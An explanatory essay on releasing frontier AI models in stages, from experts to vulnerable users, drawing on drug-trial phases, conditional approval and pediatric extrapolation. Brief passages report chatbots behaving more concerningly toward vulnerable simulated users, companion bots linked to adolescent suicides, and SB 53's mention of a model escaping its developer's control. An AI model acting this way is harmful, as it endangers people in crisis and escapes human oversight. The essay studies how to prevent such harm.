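# Widening Access to Frontier AI in Stages, from Experts to Vulnerable Users

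## What staged access means and whom it protects

Under staged access, a developer releases a new AI model to one group of users at a time, and before admitting each new group it decides whether it knows enough to do so. One possible order starts with vetted experts, moves to the general public, and ends with people the model could more easily harm, such as children or people in a mental health crisis. The main alternative is iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive versions widely and fixes problems found in use. Drug developers have long tested medicines in stages, and AI companies have begun to do something similar with some of their models, mostly because they worry about hackers.

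A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, lawmakers who need a fixed test have turned to the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). But Anthropic stayed under that figure for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). So the threshold can miss models whose capabilities put them at the frontier. The California legislature seems to have expected this kind of problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

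In staged access, more people get to use a model over time, while the model itself can stay the same. The older phrase "staged release" sometimes meant releasing successive versions of a model, as when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, weaker versions first. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission (2025) published lists staged access as one example of a safety measure, in which a company can start with vetted users before "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring".

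A gate is the decision point between two stages, together with the evidence needed to pass it. A company that waits three months and then opens its model to everyone, whatever it has learned, has delayed the release without gating it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The chapter describes a fairly complete gate. A company that signs the Code normally defines measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. If the company later makes a material change to the model, it must finish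 a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

The conditions for widening access can be much vaguer than this. OpenAI first gave its Astra model to a small group that included the US government, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a model had met that condition.

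### Three kinds of vulnerability

Vulnerable users are people who are more likely than most adults to be harmed by a given system because of their age, illness, disability, dependence or circumstances. Vulnerability is a matter of degree and depends on the threat. For example, a recent widower may be easily misled by bad investment advice but in little danger from violent role-play.

Medical ethicists have long used lists of vulnerable groups. During the revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, a code of ethics for research on people, the international federation of drug makers observed that the list is long and covers both intrinsic vulnerability and episodic vulnerability after an accident or trauma (IFPMA, 2024). The difference matters to an AI company because it determines when the company could find out that a user is vulnerable.

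Some vulnerability is long-term, most obviously when it comes from age or cognitive disability. A company can in principle check for these once, when someone opens an account, since even a child's age changes on a known schedule. The check may still be unreliable. A typed-in birth date proves little, which is one reason for age prediction. This method uses account data and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. Few people would want to send a chatbot company their medical records to prove a disability.

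Other vulnerability comes and goes. A man who signs up in good health in March may be in a manic episode by June, sleeping three hours a night and asking the chatbot how to put his savings into an invention. The signs are in what he writes, not in his account details. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots (apps that play a friend or partner), uses a taxonomy that sorts users' turns in a conversation. One of the labels is "not vulnerable", so the same person can count as vulnerable at one time and not at another. The taxonomy draws on earlier work on what people disclose to companion chatbots: life challenges, money trouble, emotional distress, and suicidal thoughts.

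Use can also create vulnerability. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may see less of their friends, and then need the chatbot more. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) discusses a related idea, "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which well-meant conversational habits reinforce a psychological risk over long use. Such a loop needs an existing risk to amplify, so this is a weaker claim than that chatbots make healthy people ill. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, divided users into four groups according to their psychological problems. During use, the vulnerable groups' emotions swung more and scored consistently lower than the healthy group's. People who were already depressed would probably score lower whatever they did, so the low scores are weak evidence that the companions caused harm. The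 swings are more informative, because they suggest that a company would have to track risk during use rather than only measure it at the start.

Giving vulnerable users access last therefore works only when the vulnerability is lasting, because a company can't delay someone's access over a bereavement that hasn't happened yet. For vulnerability that changes or develops through use, the company would have to apply safeguards to conversations and features as well as accounts, for instance by having the system respond differently once a user shows signs of crisis. That requires monitoring, which will raise false alarms and reduce users' privacy somewhat.

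### Two reasons for going in stages

Misuse risk is the risk that a user harms others with the system, while user-harm risk is the risk that the system harms the person using it. Both can justify staged access, but who should get access first depends on which risk the stages are meant to reduce.

If the worry is misuse, trusted experts go first, because others might do harm with the same access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI moving in this direction with its cybersecurity models, relying less on restricting what the models do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains the economic logic with a model in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The attacker needs only one flaw to break in.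 Giving the bank the AI early lets it repair flaws before the attack starts, but everyone else loses out while they wait. The best policy can be to withhold the AI, stage its release, or release it to everyone at once, depending on how these effects compare and how much liability for harm is best to impose. The harm in this model comes from the attacker's break-in, not from users talking to the AI.

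If staged access is meant to protect users from harm, resilient users go first because others might suffer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) define "user welfare safety" as how safe a model's advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances. They had three leading models answer questions about health and money, and had another AI model rate the answers for safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the AI judge rated the answers safe (5). When told that the user was highly vulnerable (for example, poor, isolated and chronically ill), it rated the same answers somewhat unsafe (3). Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the AI judge against human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the ratings dropped for all three models and in both subjects.

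The same person can rank very differently on the two risks, misuse and harm to the user. A lonely 15-year-old who wants someone to talk to at night is unlikely to attack a bank or build a weapon, so someone who cared only about misuse would have little reason to keep them waiting. Someone who cared about user harm would admit them near the end. Teenagers like this already use such products. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, write that vulnerable people, including adolescents in suicidal crisis, increasingly turn to companion chatbots for emotional support, and that several high-profile cases have linked these chatbots to adolescent suicides. Such cases don't show how often the suicide would not have happened without the chatbot. A professional hacker would be dangerous to others if untrustworthy, but is probably in less danger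 from the chatbot than the teenager is. Even so, vetting the hacker's employer and credentials doesn't tell a company whether the hacker is in the middle of a breakdown.

Opening a model to experts, then the public, then vulnerable users addresses two different risks. Experts come first to limit misuse, and vulnerable users come last because the model might harm them. These risks also call for different evidence before access widens. Showing that a model refuses to write malware doesn't show how it answers a suicidal teenager. A few months of use by security engineers won't reveal much about that either, since they mostly ask about code.

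SB 53 mainly addresses large-scale harm. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must describe how they review their assessments of such risks when they decide to deploy a model. The definition would not cover a chatbot that worsened the depression of thousands of people in separate conversations.

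### Drug trials, and chatbots that are already out

Drug testing is the most developed case of staging for the sake of the people who take the product. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US drug regulator, sets out four phases:

- In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients for several months, to learn how much of it the body tolerates and what its immediate side effects are.
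- In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients for several months to two years, to study side effects and get early evidence on whether it works.
- In Phase 3, they test it on 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, to find out whether it benefits them and to collect most of the safety data.
- In Phase 4, after approval, they study it in several thousand patients as part of safety monitoring on the market.

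Drug trials enroll more people as confidence grows, and healthy volunteers often go first, though researchers test cancer drugs on patients from the start. But none of the four phases is specifically for children or other vulnerable groups, so a drug can complete all four while its effects on them remain unknown.

Companies opened consumer chatbots to the public through websites and apps without even this much staging, so healthy adults, teenagers and people in crisis all started using them at about the same time. By March 2025, ChatGPT had 41.3 million users in the EU alone, according to Kempermann and colleagues. For chatbots, staging therefore often means distinguishing between groups of users after release. A company that already serves nearly everyone starts to treat teenagers differently from adults, or closes some features to some users.

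Because people already use AI models, a restriction can take away something they have and may rely on. Their use also provides a large record to learn from, which the developer of a new drug doesn't have at Phase 1. When a company holds a new model back from some group, those people will often go on using the old one. The company's decision about access should therefore depend on whether the new model is more or less dangerous for them than the one they have now. If the new model is better at recognising a suicidal user, keeping it from teenagers could do harm.

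### What the evidence can show

The cleanest test of staged access would be to release one frontier model in stages, release an identical one to everyone at once, and compare the harms. Companies release each model only once, so researchers have to rely on less direct evidence.

Drug-trial statistics can show how many people a stage must include before a harm of a given rarity is likely to appear. The same calculation applies to chatbots, but it doesn't establish how rare their harms are. Some medicines have hurt people who were left out of the trials, so a good result in one group may not hold in another. Because these cases are all known failures, they don't give a failure rate. The history of AI releases is useful more narrowly for seeing what companies did before widening access and whether their restrictions held.

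The great advantage of observing public use is that it includes people who are really in trouble. Its weakness is that distress may be what leads people to chatbots. If heavy users turn out to be lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have brought them to the chatbot, or both may be true.

Simulations suit a gate well because a developer can run them before release without exposing anyone to harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored how concerning chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10, in conversations with simulated users. Simulated users with a mental health vulnerability drew significantly more concerning behaviour than a simulated healthy adult with the same six kinds of intent (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap). A gate for vulnerable users would need to test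 both for this and for the separate problem in *Safe for Whom?*, where the answers stayed the same and only the person receiving them changed.

In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve the problem by explaining their situation. They added up to five personal facts to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave when it didn't know who was asking. They tested only single questions, so longer conversations might go better or worse. Simulations of either kind don't show what a real person would do after reading the answer.

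Randomised experiments with volunteers can establish cause, because chance decides who gets which version of a chatbot. But no ethical researcher would assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot expected to be worse for them, so the people at greatest risk are the hardest to study this way. When a company changes a product for teenagers, researchers can instead compare what happened to actual users before and after. However, they can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months unless a comparable group kept the old version.

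## What each stage of a drug trial can detect, and how approval is made conditional

Each phase of drug testing is designed to detect something that requires more participants than the phase before. In Phase 1, researchers give a small dose to a few volunteers, measure how quickly their bodies absorb and clear the drug, and watch for reactions before giving a larger dose to the next few. Phase 1 usually includes 20 to 100 people, which is enough to find a tolerable dose because everyone who takes the drug provides a measurement.

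Cancer researchers often use the "3+3" design to raise doses. Three patients take a dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three take a higher one. If one of the three reacts severely, three more take the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a severe reaction. They stop raising the dose if two patients at the same dose react severely. This is a gate with the evidence and threshold fixed beforehand, but a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients will still pass about half the time. Researchers accept that risk partly because they watch each patient closely and expose only a handful.

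In Phase 2, researchers often try more than one dose, and a few hundred patients are enough to reveal the common side effects. In Phase 3, they usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison group that gets a placebo or the usual treatment. The comparison matters as much as the larger number of patients, because sick people have falls and heart attacks whether or not they take the new drug. By Phase 4, doctors can prescribe the drug to people the researchers would have turned away from the earlier trials.

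### Who is missing from the early phases

Healthy volunteers in Phase 1 are typically young or middle-aged adults with normal blood tests and no regular medication. Entry rules are looser by Phase 3 but still commonly exclude pregnant women, people with poor kidney or liver function, and anyone likely to die of something else before the trial ends. Drugs are usually tested in children later, in separate trials.

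Part of the reason is ethical. A young child can't consent to a risk that nobody has measured, and a drug that is safe for a pregnant woman may still harm the fetus. Bodies also differ. An old person's kidneys may clear a drug much more slowly than a young person's, so an ordinary dose builds up into an overdose. People with several illnesses often take several medicines, any of which might interact with the new one. When one of these patients faints, it is hard to tell why.

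Companies also have reasons to leave frail patients out of trials that have less to do with protecting anyone. Frail patients drop out more often, and a drug's benefit is harder to distinguish from noise in a very mixed group. A company that wants a clear result from a small trial therefore has some incentive to pick healthier people. As a result, the evidence at approval is often best for the patients who were least likely to be harmed. An AI company that tests a model on its own staff and a few software firms gets a similarly lopsided sample, probably unintentionally.

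### The rule of three

If nobody in a drug trial has the reaction that the researchers feared, the drug may still cause it, but the reaction can't be very common. A short calculation gives the highest rate consistent with seeing no cases.

Let p be the true chance that the drug harms any one person. The chance that one person escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

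(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least one case would have turned up more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper bound at 95% confidence. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero.

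If a company opens a new model to 3,000 early users and none comes to serious harm, the upper bound on the overall rate of serious harm is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. But if 1% of those users are vulnerable, the bound for those 30 people is 3/30, or about 1 in 10. A harm that affects 1 in 20 vulnerable users would have about a one-in-five chance of affecting none of the 30, and a harm that affects 1 in 100 would have about a three-in-four chance. If the company then opened the model to 100 million people with the same share of vulnerable users, the 1-in-100 harm would affect 10,000 vulnerable people.

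To lower the vulnerable group's bound to 1 in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 vulnerable users without a single case. It could wait until it had 300,000 users of the same mix, or it could recruit 3,000 people from the group itself. Both options expose 3,000 vulnerable people. Recruiting them means deliberately exposing people the stages are supposed to protect, but it lets the company monitor them specifically, which nobody would be doing among the 300,000.

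The table applies the same arithmetic to the four phases, using a number of participants within the usual range for each phase and assuming that 1% come from a vulnerable group.

| Phase | Participants | Upper bound for everyone, if no cases | Participants from the 1% group | Upper bound for that group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 3 in 100 | 1 | 95 in 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 | 63 in 100 |
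| 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 60 | about 1 in 20 |

The shortcut 3/n is not accurate for one or three people, so those two bounds come from the full equation. The assumption of 1% is often generous. If the entry rules exclude a group, n is zero for that group and the trial gives no upper bound on its risk.

The bound also assumes that one user's outcome tells you nothing about another's, which fits drug trials better than chatbots. If the early users are 3,000 pupils at 100 schools, for example, pupils at the same school may share tricks for getting past the safeguards. In the worst case, where everyone at a school has the same outcome, the 3,000 pupils count as only 100 independent users, and the bound rises to 3 in 100.

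The rule also assumes that somebody notices every case. Drug trials come fairly close, because participants attend scheduled visits and doctors have to record what has happened to them. A chatbot company can see the conversation but usually not what the user does after closing the app. If it learns of only one serious harm in ten, having no known cases among 3,000 users gives an upper bound of 1 in 100. A month without cases is also weak evidence about harms that take a year to develop, as dependence might.

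Finally, the product has to stay the same during the count. A tablet contains the same molecule from one year to the next, but a company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. Strictly, each change should restart the count from zero. A demanding gate would then be almost impossible to pass, so a company would have to argue that some changes are too small to matter.

Even when all of this holds, the rule only helps with harms that are otherwise very rare. Suppose that 5% of a group of depressed users would have a crisis within six months anyway, and that a chatbot raises this to 6%. Any sizeable group will include some users who have a crisis, with or without the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to compare about 8,000 users who have the chatbot with about 8,000 who don't. So a gate for vulnerable users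 may need a comparison group and many more people than the rule of three suggests.

### Stopping a trial early

Somebody has to review the results while a trial is running, or a harmful drug might keep hurting patients until the trial ended. The company's staff are a poor choice because they want the drug to succeed. The doctors treating the patients are also a poor choice, because they often don't know who is getting which treatment and the trial works better if they don't find out.

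Many large trials therefore have an independent board, usually called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. At set intervals they look at the results for each treatment group and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

The researchers normally write the stopping rules before the trial begins, because checking repeatedly without them makes false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing and the board tests once for a difference at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of seeing one anyway. If it tests five times as the data come in, the chance rises to about 14%. The statistician Stuart Pocock's correction uses a threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five looks, which brings the total back to 5%. Other schemes require overwhelming evidence at early looks and less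 at later ones. Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit, since stopping a good drug's trial too early usually does less harm than continuing to injure people.

An AI company could copy most of this. Before widening access, it would have to specify which events count (for example, a hospital admission after a model had encouraged someone's delusion), how many would trigger a pause, and who outside the product team would see the figures. A company that chose the threshold afterwards would already know the number of cases and could set the threshold high enough to avoid a pause.

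### Conditional approval in the EU

For some patients the full evidence would come too late. EU law therefore allows a conditional marketing authorisation, in which the European Commission approves a medicine on incomplete data after the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has assessed it. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) limits the scheme to medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, medicines for recognised public health emergencies, and "orphan" medicines, which are mainly for rare diseases. The agency's scientific committee has to find that:

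- the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far;
- the company will probably be able to supply the missing clinical data;
- the medicine meets an unmet medical need, meaning that patients have no satisfactory alternative or that the medicine is a major improvement on what they have;
- the benefit to public health of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of not yet having all the data.

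Normally, only clinical data may be missing. The Commission can also accept gaps in the laboratory, animal or manufacturing data, but only in an emergency.

In return, the company takes on "specific obligations" to finish studies already running or to start new ones. The authorisation lists these obligations and their deadlines, and the agency publishes both. The package leaflet for patients must state that the approval is conditional.

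The authorisation lasts for one year. To renew it, the company applies at least six months before it expires and reports on its progress. The committee then has 90 days to reassess the benefits and risks, and it can change the obligations or their deadlines. Once the company has met its obligations, the committee can recommend an ordinary authorisation at any time.

On paper, then, a medicine leaves the market unless someone decides to keep it there, but the regulation makes this much less strict. If the company applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, so that a medicine doesn't leave the market for reasons unrelated to public health. The committee can also move a deadline, so a late study doesn't have to end the approval.

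The conditions govern the company's future studies, not the order in which patients get access. Once the Commission approves a medicine for a disease, doctors can prescribe it to everyone the approval covers, including frail patients. Similarly, a regulator could let an AI company open a model to all adults on the condition that it later submit a study of users in crisis. The permission would lapse if the company never submitted the study.

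The EU is about to replace these rules. The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of pharmaceutical law on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. The new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. The Commission's original 2023 proposal kept conditional authorisation but made renewals less frequent, yearly for the first three years and every two years after that, so the medicines that had gone longest without full evidence would be checked least often.

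### Accelerated approval and restricted distribution

The US scheme, accelerated approval, dates from 1992, when the FDA responded to patient advocates who wanted a more flexible standard. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The FDA approves a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate, a measure the agency thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. A shrinking tumour doesn't guarantee a longer life, so the company must then run confirmatory trials. The programme has brought important drugs to patients about three years earlier than the traditional route.

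An accelerated approval has no yearly expiry date and stands until the FDA or the company ends it, which can be hard to do. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* gives the example of midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure, whose withdrawal became difficult after patients, doctors and professional organisations appealed. Japan has a stricter default for regenerative medicines such as cell therapies, whose conditional approvals lapse automatically if the company doesn't obtain a standard approval within the allotted time. The midodrine case is probably more relevant to chatbots, since people who rely on a product will object to losing it, whatever the evidence.

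A regulator can also fully approve a drug but control how people get it. The FDA's 1992 rules allowed this, and since 2007 the agency has mostly done it through programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies. The strictest can require doctors to train before they prescribe the drug, pharmacies to get certified, or patients to have a test before they receive it. For example, patients who could become pregnant need negative pregnancy tests before and during treatment with isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects.

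The isotretinoin programme admits young women and repeats the pregnancy test for as long as they take the drug, because a single test at the start would miss later pregnancies. Similarly, a chatbot company that screened users only at sign-up would miss a manic episode that began three months later. But repeated checks can make a drug harder to get. For years, patients could get clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, only through a programme that tracked their blood counts. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 after deciding that it was no longer necessary and that ending it would improve access to the drug.

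### How often the promised evidence arrived

Both schemes rely on companies to finish studies of drugs they are already selling, when they have less reason to hurry. Most research on whether companies finish these studies concerns cancer drugs, which account for a large share of these approvals.

Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 cancer medicines until March 2025. The median pivotal study supporting approval measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients, and 26 of the 28 studies had no comparison group. Tibau and colleagues examined US approvals up to August 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers US approvals over a shorter period, and Tibau and colleagues probably included most of the same ones.

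| Study | Approvals | Converted or verified | Withdrawn | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | 26 (EU, 2017–2022) | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 (US, 1992–2022) | 102 | 30 | 34 |
| *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* | 90 (US, 2012–2020) | 51 | 16 | 23 |

The median time to conversion or withdrawal was 4.46 years in the EU group. In the longer US group, the median was 3.10 years to conversion and 3.82 years to withdrawal. These figures don't show that the US system is faster, because the European estimate accounts for medicines that are still unresolved, while the US medians leave out the 34 unresolved approvals, some of which may take very long.

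Only four of the 14 open European cases had passed the last deadline set at approval, according to a medicine-by-medicine list from Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues. The other ten were still open because regulators had allowed a long time, in some cases more than six years. One of the four overdue medicines, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, was still conditional three years after its deadline of March 2022. Assessing a study takes time, so a missed deadline doesn't always mean that the company was late with its data.

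*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* gives a less favorable count of obligations met by the end of 2018, a median of about seven years after approval. Half of the EU approvals had met all their clinical obligations, only one of them on time, and the other half were behind schedule. Of 17 US approvals, five had met all their obligations on time and eight had met them late. The US figures may somewhat overstate compliance, because the FDA counted an obligation as fulfilled on time when it released the company from it, as it did in five cases.

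More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs awaiting verification had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. When the FDA or the company withdrew an approval based on a trial without a comparison group, it took five years on average and ten in one case. During that time, patients were taking a drug for a use that later trials often failed to support.

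The yearly renewal requirement has ended at least one approval. The EU approved belantamab mafodotin, a drug for multiple myeloma, in August 2020. The approval ended in December 2023 after a recommendation not to renew it, though by then the drug had been on the market for more than three years.

"Verified" also doesn't necessarily mean that patients live longer. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, only 27 of the 90 approvals had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and for 33 the answer was unknown. Tibau and colleagues found an effect on survival in a third of the confirmatory trials behind the 102 converted approvals. Some of the other drugs may have helped patients in different ways, such as by delaying the disease, but a company can meet its obligation without showing whether patients live longer, which is probably what they care about most.

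Whether the confirmatory trial is already running at the time of approval may be the best predictor of how soon the company gets an answer. When it was running, conversion to full approval took a median of 2.78 years, against 5.59 years when it wasn't. Companies with promising drugs may start earlier, so the gap probably overstates the effect of an early start. But starting early plausibly helps, because once any doctor can prescribe a drug, few patients will agree to a trial in which they might not get it. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval. A chatbot company that planned to study vulnerable users after opening its model to everyone would likewise struggle to find similar people who weren't using it.

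When the FDA does not require new studies of a medicine it has approved, companies mostly study uses other than the approved one. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined 37 medicines that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 without requiring new clinical studies. The companies later ran 600 trials of these medicines, but only 72 were confined to the originally approved use, and 14 medicines had no such trial. Another 363 trials tested the medicines against new diseases, and 122 kept to the original disease but included new kinds of patients, such as children.

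## How evidence from adults is extended to children

Testing a medicine in children from scratch takes years and exposes more of them to a drug that may not work. Regulators therefore let companies use results from people they have already studied (the reference population) to reduce the testing required in a new group (the target population). This is called pediatric extrapolation when the target population is children. The reference population is usually adults, but it can also be older children.

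The current international standard is ICH E11A, a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in August 2024. Drug regulators and industry groups agree on common technical rules through the council. The FDA published the US version, *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), that December, and the guideline took effect in the EU on 25 January 2025.

### Concept, plan and execution

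EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) describes a three-part process. The company first develops an extrapolation concept, a written account of how similar the two populations are and how good the evidence for this is. The company must gather all the relevant trials, including unpublished and unsuccessful ones, and other evidence such as animal studies and health records. Expert opinion generally isn't enough by itself. The concept also lists what is still unknown.

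Next, the company writes a plan that sets out which studies will fill those gaps and how it will analyse the results. Finally, it carries out the plan and checks whether the children's results fit the assumptions in the concept. If they don't, it may have to rely less on the adult data. The results also become evidence for later programmes, so a study of 12-year-olds can help to justify a smaller study of 6-year-olds.

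Writing the concept first makes it harder for a company to decide that children resemble adults only after seeing results it likes. But the company writes both documents and saves money by studying fewer children, so the safeguard depends heavily on how closely regulators question its argument.

### What has to be similar

The concept covers three kinds of similarity between children and adults. The first is in the disease, meaning its causes, how doctors diagnose it, and how it develops with and without treatment. The second is in the drug's pharmacology, which includes how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and what the drug acts on. The third is in the response to treatment. For example, if babies don't have a certain receptor until they are six months old, a drug that acts only on that receptor can't help a younger baby, however well it works in adults. Researchers may also need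 a different way to measure the response in children. Doctors often test adults by how far they can walk in six minutes, but they can't use this test with a child who can't walk yet.

Regulators used to ask whether children and adults were similar enough, and sorted extrapolation into "full", "partial" or "none". E11A drops these categories and treats similarity as a continuum. The less similar the populations are, or the less certain their similarity is, the more the company has to study in children. The guideline includes no numerical scale, so two regulators could still ask for different studies based on the same evidence.

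Two populations that differ overall can still have similar subgroups. Most causes of heart failure differ between children and adults, but the EMA cites dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, as a cause that is similar in both. Researchers can therefore extrapolate from adults with this condition to children with it.

The heart drug sacubitril/valsartan reached children partly through this argument. When FDA approved it for adults in 2015, the agency waived the usual requirement for a study in children because experts considered children's heart failure a different disease, according to *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*. The manufacturer, Novartis, decided to run a trial in 360 children anyway. In 2017, an FDA workshop concluded that adults with dilated cardiomyopathy not caused by blocked arteries were similar enough to the children after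 all. The main adult trial had included 1,810 such patients, and the drug had reduced their rate of hospital admission for heart failure or death from heart disease by 25% compared with enalapril, an older drug.

The children's trial now mainly had to link the evidence from adults to children. In the first 110 children, a blood marker of heart strain fell by 44% on the new drug and 33% on enalapril, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the fall was at least as large as in adults, and FDA accepted this as a reasonable basis for inferring that the drug would help children too (*Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure*). In 2019 it approved the drug from the age of one, largely on adult data (*Pediatric heart failure in the era of cardio-immunology*). The full trial later found no significant difference between the two drugs in children's outcomes over a year, so the case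 for preferring the new drug in children still rests mainly on adult data. The result doesn't refute the extrapolation, since children in both groups improved and the trial was probably too small to detect a 25% difference.

### From blood samples to randomised trials

The table shows the main study designs in E11A, roughly in order of how demanding they are. Occasionally, when existing evidence is very strong, a company may not need to collect new data in children.

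| Study in children | What researchers measure | When it may be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure matching | Drug levels in the blood | There is strong evidence that the disease is similar and that the same drug levels have the same effect |
| Exposure and biomarker study | Drug levels and a biological sign of the drug's effect | Drug levels alone can't establish a benefit, but the biological sign tracks benefit in adults |
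| Single-group study | Patients' outcomes, against a target set beforehand | No suitable comparison treatment exists, or the adult approval relied on the same design |
| Externally controlled study | Patients' outcomes, against those of patients outside the study | Good data on comparable patients exist |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes in children whom chance assigns to the drug or a comparison | Too much is uncertain for the other designs |

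In exposure matching, researchers look for the dose that gives children the same amount of drug in the blood as adults get from an effective dose. They start with the range of blood levels that worked in adults and predict a dose for each age or weight group, using a model of how body weight and organ maturity affect the drug. They give that dose to a fairly small number of children, take blood samples, and check how many children fall within a range set beforehand. If too many fall outside it, they adjust the dose. They don't have to test whether the drug cures the children, provided that the link adult trials found between those blood levels and a benefit is the same in children.

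Epilepsy is the standard example. In 2017 and 2018, FDA approved four drugs for children aged four and over with partial onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. The evidence that the drugs worked came from adults, though the companies still had to collect dosing and safety data in children. In 2019 the agency lowered the minimum age for this approach to two, according to RAPS (2019), a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA's *Drugs for the Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2024) sets it at one month. Each step extended the approach to younger children, but only for this kind of seizure, and the 2019 step left out children whose seizures came with certain severe brain disorders.

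According to *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*, FDA doesn't require even a separate dosing study for one form of juvenile arthritis. The agency lets companies combine adult trials with data from children who have a related disease.

Even when a randomised trial in children is needed, it can be smaller than the adult one. A company might accept a higher chance of a false positive than the usual 5%, or tolerate more uncertainty about whether the drug is slightly worse than the standard treatment, but it has to justify this in advance.

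### Including adolescents from the start

Companies have traditionally waited to start pediatric trials until they finished adult trials or got the drug approved. By then doctors may be prescribing the drug to children anyway, which slows recruitment and delays the evidence further.

E11A therefore strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or running a parallel trial for them, when the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response are similar enough in both groups. Adolescents generally process drugs much as adults do, so a separate dosing study may be unnecessary, though researchers have to consider whether the adult dose is too high for lighter patients. They can then analyse the two groups together.

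There are practical and ethical obstacles to running trials with adolescents. Parents must give permission, and the adolescent must also agree. An ethics committee may accept a placebo group for adults but not for 14-year-olds, or may set a stricter limit on risk. The trial may also need clinics that specialise in children. A parallel trial avoids some of these problems.

Including a few adolescents in a trial also doesn't show that the drug is safe for them. Their results barely affect the overall result, and there are usually too few of them to analyse separately. The EMA advises caution in interpreting results from such subgroups.

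### Why safety is harder to extrapolate

The US rule that introduced pediatric extrapolation in 1994 covered whether a drug works, but companies still had to supply additional safety information from children where needed. Yao, the rapporteur for the ICH E11A guideline, summarised the old position as "Safety cannot be fully extrapolated" in *ICH E11A*, a set of slides on the guideline's development. According to the EMA, regulators generally considered it unacceptable to extrapolate safety at all.

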